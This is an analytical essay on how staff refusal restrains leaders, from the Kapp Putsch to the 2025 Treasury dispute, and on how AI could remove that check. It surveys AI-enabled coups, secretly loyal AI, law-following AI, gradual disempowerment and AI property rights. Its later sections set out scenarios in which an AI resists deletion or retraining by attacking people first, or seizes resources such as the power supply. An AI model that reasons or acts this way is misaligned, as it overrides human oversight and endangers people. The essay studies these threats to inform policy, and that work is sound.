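The second condition matters most for nominal authority. Green (2022), whom Dedyaev cites, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found that this oversight often gives them no meaningful control. The oversight can even make a bad decision look legitimate. Dedyaev argues that this finding applies mainly when people review finished decisions. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff use a risk score when they decide, and their override rate is published. But families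 there had no effective appeal, and nine years of outside criticism did not change any of the features Dedyaev tracked.

Agencies also find it easier to report the benefits of punishment than the benefits of help. New York's labour department claimed to have prevented more than $36 billion of unemployment fraud, but could not document the figure when the state's auditor asked. An agency cannot easily count the people who would have become homeless without help, unless it pays researchers to estimate the number.

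Dedyaev says that one administrative decision started the unemployment system MiDAS, and that reversing it took nine years and a $20 million settlement. His own timeline dates the automatic accusations to 2013–2015, so much of the nine years went into compensating people. He also dismisses crisis as an explanation, partly because he says both unemployment systems arose from the pandemic, but MiDAS was introduced in 2013. He did all the coding himself. The main experimental evaluation of the Los Angeles programme was still unpublished.

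Some agencies cannot copy Los Angeles, because they have to recover overpayments. They could still suspend a debt during an appeal and require officials to prove the money is owed. Either rule would have made Robodebt's errors expensive for the government much sooner.

### Trust and the feeling of control

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, surveyed 1,198 people in the United Kingdom. Each person read three short descriptions of government work, one on taxes, one on welfare and one on bail. Each description, chosen at random, had human officials doing the work, AI doing it with clear benefits, or AI doing it with the same benefits and one added risk. The risk was either that the government would become dependent on the AI, that the AI's decisions would be hard to challenge, or that they would be hard to understand.

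On a seven-point scale, trust in government averaged 3.21 for human officials and 3.71 for AI presented with benefits only. But people's sense of losing control also rose, from 4.14 to 4.50. They could expect better service and still feel they had less say.

Reading about the added risks had much larger effects. Perceived loss of control rose to between 5.36 and 5.43, and trust fell below its level for human officials. A loss of control was felt by 45% of people who read about human officials and 82% of those who read about dependence on AI. Between 66% and 71% of those who read about a risk wanted the government to use less AI.

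These larger effects are less surprising, since the descriptions mentioned the risks and none described the failings of human officials. The survey also measured feelings, which can be wrong in either direction. A government could reassure people with a prominent appeals page even if appeals almost never changed a decision.

### Whether AI destroys institutions

The law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue more broadly in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that current AI systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as universities, the press and the rule of law. They think using AI as its makers intend is enough to cause this damage, even without misuse or a malicious government.

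Hartzog and Silbey argue that institutions such as courts and universities last because people accept them and because they can adapt. People accept them because they can see who is responsible for a decision and can object to it, and the institutions adapt as their members argue with one another. They say AI weakens institutions in three ways. People who hand skilled work to AI lose expertise. Automating a decision removes the moments when someone might have stopped to think or disagree. People who consult a machine instead of a colleague lose the relationships that hold an institution together.

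Andrew Perlman replied that claims that AI destroys institutions need a baseline. Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reports his argument that Hartzog and Silbey neglect cases where AI might help, and that they compare AI with institutions as they ought to work, when real ones are often slow and unfair. For example, a worker who has waited two years for an employment tribunal to hear her claim is getting little transparent deliberation.

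The evidence from welfare and the Post Office supports Perlman on the larger claim. Horizon was an accounting program and Robodebt used simple division, so institutions can do this kind of damage without advanced AI. Los Angeles and Michigan both automated part of welfare, with very different results, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI inherently harms institutions.

Hartzog and Silbey have a stronger argument about lost chances to disagree. For Robodebt, the baseline Perlman asks about was clearly a compliance officer who could ask an employer for payslips, a step the government had largely removed to save money.

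## Refusal by staff as a limit on leaders

When leaders need people to carry out an order, those people can refuse. Robodebt's frontline staff could do little to stop the scheme, because software did work that had once given compliance officers a chance to decline to raise a debt.

### How refusal works

Suppose a president wants to cut off federal payments to a city that voted against him. A lawyer has to approve the instruction, an official has to sign it, and payment staff have to enter it. Any of them can refuse, stall, or tell a court or a journalist. The president then has to persuade them, replace them or give up. Persuading or replacing them takes time and draws attention to the order.

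Staff can stop the president by refusing an order only if he needs their work. They must also know what the order is for, unlike a substation technician who moves cables on an AI's instructions without knowing why. They have to expect others to refuse too, since someone who refuses alone may lose her job and change nothing. Few people will take that risk without some protection, such as a law against dismissing them or a good chance that the president will soon be out of office.

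Disclosing an order takes far fewer people than blocking it. Suppose everyone who handles a secret order has a 1% chance of disclosing it, independently of the others. If n people handle it, the chance that at least one of them talks is:

1 − (1 − 0.01)^n

The result is 87% for 200 people and about 10% for ten. Blocking a task is harder because the leader needs only one person willing to do it. If any of ten officials can sign an order, and each is independently 90% likely to refuse, the chance that all ten refuse is 0.9^10, or 35%. In practice, people watch their colleagues, so they tend to refuse together or not at all.

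In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also left rather than do it, but the third-ranking official carried out the order. The two departures still showed the public what Nixon was doing, and he resigned ten months later.

### The Kapp Putsch of 1920

In March 1920 the general Walther von Lüttwitz and the provincial official Wolfgang Kapp tried to overthrow the Weimar Republic, Germany's first democracy. The government had ordered a far-right brigade of about 5,000 men to disband. On the night of 12 March its commander, Hermann Ehrhardt, marched it towards Berlin instead.

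The elected government's generals were the first to refuse an order that night. Brecht (1966) recalled in *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920* that the defence minister asked them to fight the brigade and all but one advised against it. Most of the ministers fled, eventually to Stuttgart, leaving behind a call for a general strike.

Arnold Brecht, a senior official at the Chancellery, remembered how unconvincing unstamped decrees had looked after the revolution of 1918, so he put all the Chancellery's metal stamps in his overcoat. When one of Kapp's men asked whether he was willing to work for the Chancellor, Brecht replied that he already did, meaning the elected one, and left with the stamps.

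In *Gene Sharp's account of Kapp Putsch, Germany (1920)*, the political scientist describes how Kapp's daughter was supposed to draft his manifesto but found no typist or typewriter at the Chancellery, so the text was too late for the Sunday papers. Kapp also asked the central bank, the Reichsbank, for ten million marks. The bank required an authorised official's signature, and every undersecretary in the ministries had refused to sign. Although Kapp's troops occupied the capital, when he signed the request himself, the cashier rejected his signature as worthless.

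Lüttwitz had promised the soldiers higher pay, so the coup's leaders needed the money. They ordered their men to take it by force if necessary, according to Swarthmore College's Global Nonviolent Action Database. Körner (2023) writes in *Der Prozess gegen die Kapp-Putschisten vor dem Reichsgericht* that Ehrhardt said he was no bank robber and gave up the pay rise.

By then up to 12 million people were on strike. Berlin had no trams, gas or electricity, and telegraph clerks ignored the new regime's authority. On 15 March Kapp's government threatened strike pickets with death, but the strike kept spreading. Two days later the Berlin Security Police demanded Kapp's resignation, and he gave up less than five days after the coup began.

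The officials' refusal and the strike happened at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the coup's failure. Brecht gave equal weight to the officials, the workers and the shallowness of the venture, but he was one of the officials and may have overrated their role. The historian Sebastian Haffner thought most senior officials sympathised with the coup and were waiting to see who would win. Officials in the eastern provinces did obey Kapp. Kapp had taken power without a list of ministers, and a better-prepared plotter might have found people to sign.

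Conditions for refusing were unusually good. Kapp had announced what he was doing, and everyone knew from the call for a strike that others would refuse too. The elected government was still giving orders from Stuttgart and might soon return to reward or punish its staff.

Other officials were much gentler with the plotters. Körner reports that the Berlin police let Kapp fly to Sweden. The court convicted only one of the three men it tried and gave him the minimum sentence of five years. Lüttwitz later sued successfully for his pension.

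### When officials comply

In January 1933 President Hindenburg appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor. Brecht observed that most ministry officials sided with the constitutional president, as they had in 1920. They had refused to serve Kapp because he was not the lawful chancellor, but Hitler was. In April, after Brecht had lost his own post, a new law removed Jews and political opponents from the civil service, and their colleagues administered it.

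Even people who know what an order means and can safely refuse it often obey. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning describes how a German police battalion of about 500 men received orders in July 1942 to shoot the Jews of Józefów, in occupied Poland. Before the killing began, the commander offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen accepted. Browning estimates that 10% to 20% of the men assigned to shoot avoided it, including those who dropped out later. The others killed about 1,500 people.

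The men who refused did not save anyone, because their comrades took their places. Refusal seems to protect people most when a leader breaks rules that staff are used to following, and least when staff have learned to despise the victims.

### The US Treasury dispute of 2025

The US Treasury sends nearly 90% of federal payments, worth more than $5 trillion a year, after other agencies decide whom to pay and certify each payment. In January 2025, soon after President Trump took office, people from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team led in practice by Elon Musk, asked for access to the payment systems. David Lebryk, the Treasury's most senior career official, resisted. The department put him on leave, and he retired at the end of the month. The new Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, approved the access.

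The Treasury said the newcomers could only read the data. It later admitted that it had mistakenly, and briefly, given one of them the ability to change a payment system. According to its court filings, staff also began holding some foreign-aid payments so that the State Department could review them.

Lebryk refused almost alone, and the administration needed only to replace him. But his departure made the dispute public, and within about a week 19 states had sued. On 8 February a federal judge temporarily barred political appointees and the DOGE team from the systems. That spring, after the department had trained and vetted the new staff, the court loosened the restrictions, and the administration got access under conditions it had not originally accepted.

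### AI systems that obey one leader

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove the need for willing staff. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, and this dependence spreads power through society. If AI systems could do all this work and obeyed one person, he would no longer have to win anyone over. He could replace strikers and, eventually, the allies who had helped him.

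Coup plotters have often needed few people. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some carried out by only a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be. A leader whose robot soldiers obeyed only him could ignore that loyalty if he had enough robots to hold off the rest of the army.

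Forethought does not expect AI to obey leaders blindly by default, since many people will want military systems to follow the law. But a head of state usually has a formal right to command the army, so he can plausibly demand that its robots obey him. Developers may also struggle to specify what a robot should do when authorities disagree about what is legal. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the military rushes to match a rival power and buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without anyone having settled which takes priority.

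The report also warns that AI systems could be secretly loyal to someone, most likely an executive of the company that built them. An executive who had replaced engineers with obedient AI could order it to build the same hidden loyalty into each new generation of AI, until systems with that loyalty reached the army. A third danger is that a few people could have sole access to the most capable AI and use it to plan a takeover or hack military systems.

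These scenarios are illustrations, and the military ones require robots that can replace soldiers. Timothy B. Lee's doubts about robots' hands and reliability are a reason to expect such robots later rather than sooner. AI could already do much of the office work in Kapp's story, including typing his manifesto on the Saturday. Payment software might have rejected his signature, as the cashier did, and threats from soldiers would not have changed the result, but somebody could have added his name to the list of authorised signatories. Automation also makes secrets easier to keep. In the earlier example, cutting the number of people who handle an order from 200 to ten lowers the chance of disclosure from 87% to about 10%.

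### The automated executive

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked at the Justice Department, argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) that American presidents could gain much of this control with existing AI. According to the theory of the unitary executive, which the Supreme Court increasingly accepts, the president alone should control the whole executive branch. Rozenshtein thinks the main obstacle has always been practical, because one person cannot supervise nearly 3 million employees, who may delay his instructions, misread them or not know what he wants.

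Agencies could run every memo through an AI model trained on the president's speeches, orders and posts. The model could predict the president's opinion even on subjects the president had never thought about, such as wetland permits or organic food labels. Software could also search employees' messages for signs of dissent. In early 2025 DOGE used Llama 2, an AI model from Meta, to sort federal workers' replies to a mass email that offered them a way to resign. Sorting replies is much simpler than measuring loyalty, but Llama 2 was already an old model, and current ones can do far more.

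Staff can quietly delay an order because their managers cannot easily tell a reluctant employee from a busy one. Software that compares thousands of similar tasks could reveal the difference, or at least give managers a reason to ask about a delay. Such monitoring would weaken refusal as a limit on leaders even if it replaced no one.

Rozenshtein also expects AI to remove some of the discretion that softens harsh laws. Immigration officers, for example, cannot pursue every case, so they have to choose. A system that found every visa overstay and started proceedings automatically would end that choice. Congress may have set some penalties on the assumption that officials would overlook minor offences.

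DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, replied that a president would gain more from a single model that gathered information from the whole government and advised him directly. Max Weber described political masters as dilettantes because their officials knew more than they did. Such a model could narrow that gap, so officials could no longer stop a policy just by withholding what they know. It could also flatter the president, and DiNapoli warned of an echo chamber at the top of government.

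In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (May 2026), which sets out questions for researchers, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter noted that people who receive an unlawful order have reasons to refuse that AI would lack by default. The law protects them if they refuse, a later government may prosecute them if they obey, and they have their own moral and political views. The public learned of the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq because people spoke up, but AI systems built to keep government secrets would not leak them. AI could also act too quickly for a court to intervene.

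These are mostly predictions about systems governments have not yet deployed, and some of the risks depend on how developers design those systems. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could obey court orders automatically or report abuses to Congress. A court that could rely on such software would depend less on the executive's staff to enforce its judgments.

### Resistance to lawful policies

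Staff can also block lawful policies that voters have chosen. The generals of 1920 would not defend an elected government, and Frederick the Great's officials ignored his decrees against serfdom. If voters elect a president who promised to cut spending and officials delay the cuts for four years, the voters lose some control over policy. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that people can reasonably disagree about how much bureaucratic friction should limit a president. Rozenshtein thinks the friction may protect against tyranny, but he also expects AI to make government faster and less biased.

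The objection is strongest against quiet delay, which is hard to challenge. When an official refuses openly and gives a legal reason, her superiors can overrule her and a court can decide who was right. The objection is much weaker when the order is illegal, because winning an election does not entitle a president to break the law.

People often disagree about which kind of order they are dealing with. Bessent worked for an elected president, the Senate had confirmed him, and deciding who may see the Treasury's systems is normally part of a secretary's job. Whether the Treasury could hold back money that Congress had approved and an agency had certified was a separate legal question. Critics could say Lebryk was obstructing his new bosses, while supporters could say he was protecting Congress's control of spending. The courts were better placed than either side to settle the question, but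 without his refusal it might have reached them much later.

### Law-following AI

Some researchers want to build "law-following AI", which would refuse an illegal order no matter who gave it. An AI payment agent of this kind would refuse a president's order to cut off the city in the earlier example if the law entitled the city to its money. Forethought recommends this as a general rule for AI developers, along with a separate ban on helping to insert secret loyalties, since inserting one may not be illegal.

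The system still needs a way to decide what the law means when people disagree. Forethought considers three approaches and finds problems with all of them:

- **Following the authors' intentions.** This would give whoever wrote the rules too much power, because they might have had intentions that nobody else could see in the text.
- **Predicting how a court or committee would rule.** The committee could then seize power itself. If a supreme court today claimed the powers of the president and the legislature, soldiers would probably ignore it, but fully deferential AI would not.
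- **Interpreting the text independently.** The system might act on a loophole that no one had anticipated.

Forethought mainly recommends testing systems on an enormous number of unusual cases before relying on them. One partial solution would be for AI to obey actual court rulings and to continue existing practice until a court rules. In the Treasury dispute, payments would have gone out as usual until a judge decided. But this default would favour old policies over those of a newly elected government, as slow officials do.

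An AI system that follows the law protects people from a leader who breaks it, but gives them little protection from a leader who has already changed the law to make it unjust. A system that followed German law in April 1933 would have dismissed Jewish civil servants, as the human officials did.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic's constitution for its general-access Claude models, which the company published in January 2026 and uses in training, asks Claude to do more than obey the law. Claude should see itself as one of the "many hands" that people seizing power illegitimately have traditionally needed. It should refuse to help them, even if Anthropic makes the request, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider how people are gaining it, whether courts, elections or the press can still hold them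 to account, and whether they are acting openly.

The constitution also limits how Claude may resist. Claude may decline openly but should not lie to its overseers or sabotage their work. For now, Anthropic asks Claude to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission, because the company thinks Claude's judgment is not yet good enough. Mistaken accusations could do great harm when millions of people use the same model. Replacing an official with Claude could therefore preserve refusal while removing a possible source of disclosure, and one person's disclosure can expose an order.

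Copies of a model also tend to make the same decision, so ten copies of Claude provide far less protection than ten officials who think for themselves. If the model recognises an illegitimate order, nearly every copy may refuse it, a more uniform refusal than Kapp's opponents could count on. But a false justification that persuades one copy may persuade them all, and Forethought notes that leaders could use AI to write it. Anthropic could also retrain the model or change the constitution, which covers only its general-access models.

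A leader can also choose different software. Rozenshtein points out that Meta could not stop DOGE from using Llama, because anyone can download the model and run it. In Emerson's terms, a model's refusal provides little leverage over a leader who can get the same work done with a model that complies.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The companies that supply AI can also refuse. Forethought hopes they will write limits into their government contracts, because a government cannot change a contract's terms by itself. But a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic showed that a government has other ways to respond.

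Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

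The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The same ability lets a supplier build a model that refuses to help with a coup. A military commander cannot easily tell in advance whether a supplier will use that ability only against illegal orders, and Forethought's own warning about secret loyalties is mainly about AI executives. The government therefore had a serious concern, though it could have stopped buying from Anthropic without labelling the company a risk.

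Neither the company nor the government is a good choice to set the limits alone. Voters did not elect Anthropic's managers and cannot remove them. The government answers to voters, but the limits are supposed to restrain its own power, and a ban on mass surveillance does little if the agency that wants to conduct the surveillance can waive the ban. A supplier's refusal also fails if a competitor accepts the work, just as Nixon needed only one willing official.

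Congress has a better claim to decide, since it is elected and controls military spending. O'Keefe and colleagues ask how far Congress could limit what government AI does by attaching conditions to purchases. Rozenshtein expects difficulties, because a president can veto restrictions on his own power, interpret them narrowly or use secrecy to keep AI systems from scrutiny.

Forethought also suggests keeping more people in the chain of command. Junior officers could each control a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general who wanted to use many of them would have to persuade many officers. Another option is to require several people to approve any order to a large group of weapons and to let a court veto it. Either arrangement would recreate some of the dependence that stopped Kapp. But the officers would need enough time and information to judge an order, or they would be in the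 same position as the bank employee with 96 seconds for each transfer.

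## Legal rights of people whom institutions no longer need

Kapp's coup failed in 1920 because he needed people who could refuse to work for him. Legal rights should also protect people who have no work to withhold. Suppose the bank employee from the landlord's case has retired. She owns a flat, draws a pension and votes, but no institution depends on her work. If AI systems ran the courts, the bank, the pension fund and the land registry, those institutions would not depend on her former colleagues either. Her rights might still protect her, or they might remain on record without anyone having a reason to respect them.

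### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence slowly, with no coup and no moment when AI takes over. The core of the argument has four steps:

1. States and economies need people. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers.
2. This need keeps institutions responsive to people, in addition to what people achieve by voting or choosing what to buy.
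3. AI takes over the work, so the need disappears.
4. People keep their formal rights, but those rights have less and less effect on what institutions do.

The losses could also reinforce one another. A company that makes money without workers can spend some of it on lobbying, and the resulting laws can help it make more. *Intelligence Curse* similarly argues that powerful people would have less incentive to keep the social contract once AI mattered more than workers.

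Governments need people today. Taxes on labour are their largest source of revenue, according to *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026).

It is less clear that being needed gives people a say. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, argued on the *80,000 Hours Podcast* that liberal democracy arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete. Britain extended the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, after a war it could not have fought without them. But after the Black Death made peasants scarcer across Europe in the fourteenth century, serfdom declined in England, while landlords in much of eastern Europe later tightened it. Scarcity helped peasants only where they could leave or resist. The slaves Weber described likewise gained nothing from being indispensable.

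The third step is a forecast, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technical progress will continue uninterrupted. Progress in software has given little reason to doubt that assumption, but robots may take much longer, and laws can reserve tasks for people even after machines can do them.

The fourth step is the most disputed. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a form of corporation for AI agents, argues that protection against disempowerment has to be political and that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections might continue but expect them to matter less.

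A vote has force if someone or something reliably carries out the result. Software could do this without needing voters for anything else. If it paid whatever pension parliament had last approved, a retired employee would get her money whether or not she was useful. But the payments would be secure only if anyone able to alter the software had a reason not to.

### Governments that live on oil

Some governments already depend less on their citizens' work because they get their income largely from a resource such as oil. Political scientists call these countries "rentier states". A government that does not need to tax its citizens has less reason to bargain with them, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that income from AI could have the same effect.

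Irwin and colleagues overstate the comparison. They name Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as resource-rich states and write that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty. But Saudi Arabia and Oman are high-income countries whose governments provide free schooling and health care, although their citizens cannot vote their rulers out. The two countries are therefore better evidence that people can live comfortably without a say in government than that governments stop looking after people they don't need.

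Oil may not be the reason oil-rich countries lack democracy. In a 2011 study, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods, some from as early as 1800, and found that they generally did not become less democratic as they came to rely on oil and minerals. Many oil monarchies were undemocratic before anyone found oil there. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to hinder democracy after the 1970s, when governments took control of the industry from foreign companies and received much more of the income. If they are right, the effect of AI on democracy may depend heavily on who collects the profits.

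Norway found its first large oil field in 1969, when it was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service. The state takes most of the profits and saves them in a fund worth roughly $2 trillion, or more than $300,000 per resident. The government normally aims to spend only about 3% of the fund a year. Norway is good evidence that institutions built before the money arrives can survive it. But its government has never been able to do without its people, because it still needs nurses, teachers, soldiers and taxpayers.

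The Saudi government has also depended on its citizens, at least to remain peaceful. When protests spread through the Arab world in 2011, the king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits. Citizens had some leverage because they could cause unrest, and human police and soldiers might have refused to suppress it. Automated security forces could remove that leverage as well.

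A legal claim to resource income can be weaker than it looks, even for people who can vote. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, under a formula set by law. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half of the money, cutting the payment from about $2,050 to $1,022 a person. The state's supreme court upheld the veto. Alaskans could still vote him out, and his successor won in 2018 after promising full dividends.

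Irwin and colleagues want governments to tax AI while those governments still have an incentive to. They propose a percentage tax on the price of tokens, the units of text that AI models process and companies bill for. Only final consumers would pay the tax, which would give a government some reason to want people to have money. That reason would be weak if most people's money came from the government.

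### Rich, but with little control

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that people probably could not protect themselves by owning the AI economy, even if everyone obeyed the law. It compares them to the landed aristocracy, who owned most of the capital and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution but lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years, often peacefully. Most of the growth went to new kinds of business, such as factories and railways, whose founders kept much of the profit. Investors today have a similar problem, since index funds do not include start-ups.

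People can get richer even as their share of a growing economy falls. Suppose they own the whole economy at first and keep 80% of their share each time it doubles. After ten doublings, the economy is about 1,000 times as large and people own 11% of it, so they are about 110 times as rich as before. If they keep only half of their share each time, they end up with 0.1% of the economy and are no richer than at the start.

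The essay also notes that owners often have little control over what they own. A company's managers know far more about it than its shareholders do, and the gap would widen if the managers were AI systems that thought faster than any shareholder. People could remain the legal owners of a business long after they lost the ability to direct it.

British aristocrats show that people can stay wealthy after losing political power. The House of Lords, most of whose members had inherited their seats, lost its veto over most laws in 1911, but the Grosvenor family still owns much of Mayfair and Belgravia, two of the most expensive districts in London. However, the courts and police that protect the Grosvenors' land also protect the property of a wider public, and an AI economy might not have a public that owns property.

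### Why AI systems might respect property

AI systems that owned property might be such a public. The economist Robin Hanson suggested in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 blog post, thinking of a future with very capable robots as a country to retire to. A retiree needs neighbours who obey the law and respect her savings more than she needs neighbours who share her values. Hanson argued that people could live well on their investments if robots used the same law among themselves as they used with people.

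*The case for AI property rights*, a post last edited in January 2026, gives the most developed version of this view. It asks why the rest of the United States does not seize Alaska's wealth, about $1 trillion excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take away Alaskans' rights, and they would easily win a war. Some Americans care about Alaskans, but the post argues that the main reason is fear that everybody else would wonder who was next, since people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing. Its main historical example is Russia between 1918 and 1921, where the economy collapsed after the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and took peasants' crops, although a civil war also contributed to the collapse.

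In game theory, a focal point is an arrangement that people keep to because they expect others to keep to it. If secure property is a focal point, AI systems would leave the retired employee's flat alone as long as they worried that taking it would make their own property less safe, even if they did not like people, share their values or buy anything from them. The post therefore recommends giving AI systems property rights, so that they have something to lose. It adds that AI companies would then have to train systems that wanted to repay their training costs, which would strengthen the commercial reason to make AI share human goals.

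The post considers three ways the argument could fail. A single AI system might become so powerful that it did not need any partner's trust. Several systems might coordinate so well that they could manage without property law. Or they might settle on a different focal point, a regime in which only AI systems have property rights.

The paper considers a single dominant system unlikely because it puts the chance of a rapid feedback loop, in which AI improves its own software, at only 5% to 10%. It expects AI systems to join the human economy gradually and come to depend on that economy's rules. But ten months later METR reported time horizons that were doubling every 3.6 months, so "gradually" could mean a few years, which is little time for a legal system to adapt.

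### Property rights for AI only

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems could easily respect one another's property and ignore people's. If a farmer takes eggs from a hen, his neighbours do not conclude that he will steal from them. Two AI systems could likewise agree to leave each other's things alone without agreeing that slow, weak humans own most of the Earth.

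The supplement also argues that AI systems would have better ways to establish trust. They might inspect each other's minds, or jointly build a third system to enforce their agreement. People could not take part, because they could not tell an honest design from one that would cheat them. *The case for AI property rights* had already answered that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so AI systems could not prove that they would keep a promise just by sharing their code. It added that one side could hide a flaw in the jointly built system.

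Hens are a poor comparison in one respect, because they have never owned anything. AI systems would enter an economy in which people already owned nearly everything, and would have to remove them from it. The Cherokee are a closer case. They had treaties with the United States, a written constitution and farms much like their neighbours', and in 1832 the US Supreme Court recognised their rights. Georgia nevertheless gave their land to white citizens by lottery, and in 1838 the army forced most of the Cherokee to leave.

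*The case for AI property rights* treats the removal of the Cherokee as a mistake that hurt the United States, since it made other tribes distrust American promises. That may be true, but the removal did little damage to American property law. White Georgians went on buying and selling land with confidence, including land they had won in the lottery, because they could see that the state had taken it from a group they didn't belong to. The Alaskan example works because no such distinction separates Alaskans from other Americans. The distinction between people and AI systems would be at least as easy to see as the one in Georgia.

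The supplement also imagines a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the important decisions. The mice would choose by running across options on a board, and people would have to obey. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that the humans would soon hold the real power, even if nobody could predict how. But adults who run a company for a three-year-old heir usually do not steal it, partly because other adults, including judges, would stop them. To keep their city, the mice would need someone outside it to enforce their claims.

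### Salib and Goldstein's game

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, rely on trade instead of fear about property. They model people and AI systems with conflicting goals as two players. Under current law, a company owns its AI and can delete or retrain it, so the AI has a reason to disempower people before they do so. People have a reason to act first as well. Each side can attack or leave the other alone, and the numbers stand for how much of what it wants each side gets:

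| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

People and the AI face a prisoner's dilemma. If the AI is going to attack, people get a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the AI is going to leave them alone, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for people either way, and the same is true for the AI. So both attack and get 1,000, though each would get 3,000 if both held back.

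To solve this problem, Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. An AI might then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and ordinary courts could enforce the deal. In their model, each side gains 3 from such a deal. After 1,667 deals, each has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have won by attacking. A treaty would not solve the problem, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. A right not to be switched off would not help much either, since it benefits the AI only at people's expense and people might withdraw it later.

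Salib and Goldstein treat future gains as worth as much as present ones, and suggest that discounting them would generally just increase the number of deals required. That is true only if the discount is very small. Suppose that after each deal there is a fixed chance, p, that trade ends for good. The expected total from trade is then 3/p, which exceeds the 5,000 from attacking only if p is below 0.06%. If p is 0.1%, trade is worth 3,000 in total, and attacking is better however patient the players are. The exact numbers are arbitrary, as Salib and Goldstein say, but an AI that expects to outgrow its need for people has a reason to stop trading.

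Both sides also have to trust each other. When trade is worth 6,000 to each side, either one can expect to do better by trading only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to trade too. When trade is worth 10,000, the threshold falls to about 17%. Salib and Goldstein think giving AIs legal rights would help by signalling that people intend to cooperate.

Another argument for peace is that war is wasteful. If a war between people and an AI would destroy 20% of all resources and leave the rest to the winner, and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 40% from fighting. Both would prefer a peaceful division that gave them more than that. But if the AI were 95% likely to win, it could expect 76% from a war, so people could keep at most 24% in peace, even if the land registry recorded them as owning more.

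The main objection is that AI might eventually have nothing to buy from people. Salib and Goldstein answer with comparative advantage. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in earnings, so she pays an accountant $300 to do it. Similarly, an AI that is better than people at everything could hire them to maintain its servers if its computing time were worth more elsewhere.

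Trade protects people only if keeping them alive uses little of whatever the AI is short of. An AI short of chips might hire people, because people do not need chips. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy might do better to take the power supply and let people starve. Even when the AI has reason to trade, trade protects only people who can work, so a retired employee would depend on workers who earned enough to support her.

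Others object that property would make AI more dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that AI systems with rights could multiply until they outnumbered people. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which robots become legal persons and people end up as a minority of voters. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI any right to copy or improve itself, or to keep its activities private, and they take no firm position on whether it should vote. They would also grant it property rights only on the condition that it not use its wealth to increase its ability to harm people.

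*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes that each AI permanently own the computing resources it needs to exist. That would make it legally difficult to shut down a dangerous system, although *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that courts already balance rights against safety and could allow a shutdown after a fair procedure. Salib and Goldstein's narrower proposal seems safer, but it relies on people being able to enforce its conditions on AI systems that may by then be richer than they are.

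### What protects children and pensioners

Pensioners and children already depend on people who could take what they have. Hanson asked in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* why nobody robs or kills retirees, who do little paid work. He answered that an attack on them would be hard to organise and would make every other small group fear being next. Retirees are also so well connected that they would hear of the plan early, and many people would defend them.

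People whom institutions no longer need have weaker legal claims than many of them probably think. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the US Supreme Court ruled that people who have paid Social Security taxes do not own their future pensions, and that Congress can change them. Congress rarely cuts pensions because pensioners vote in large numbers and most younger voters expect to grow old.

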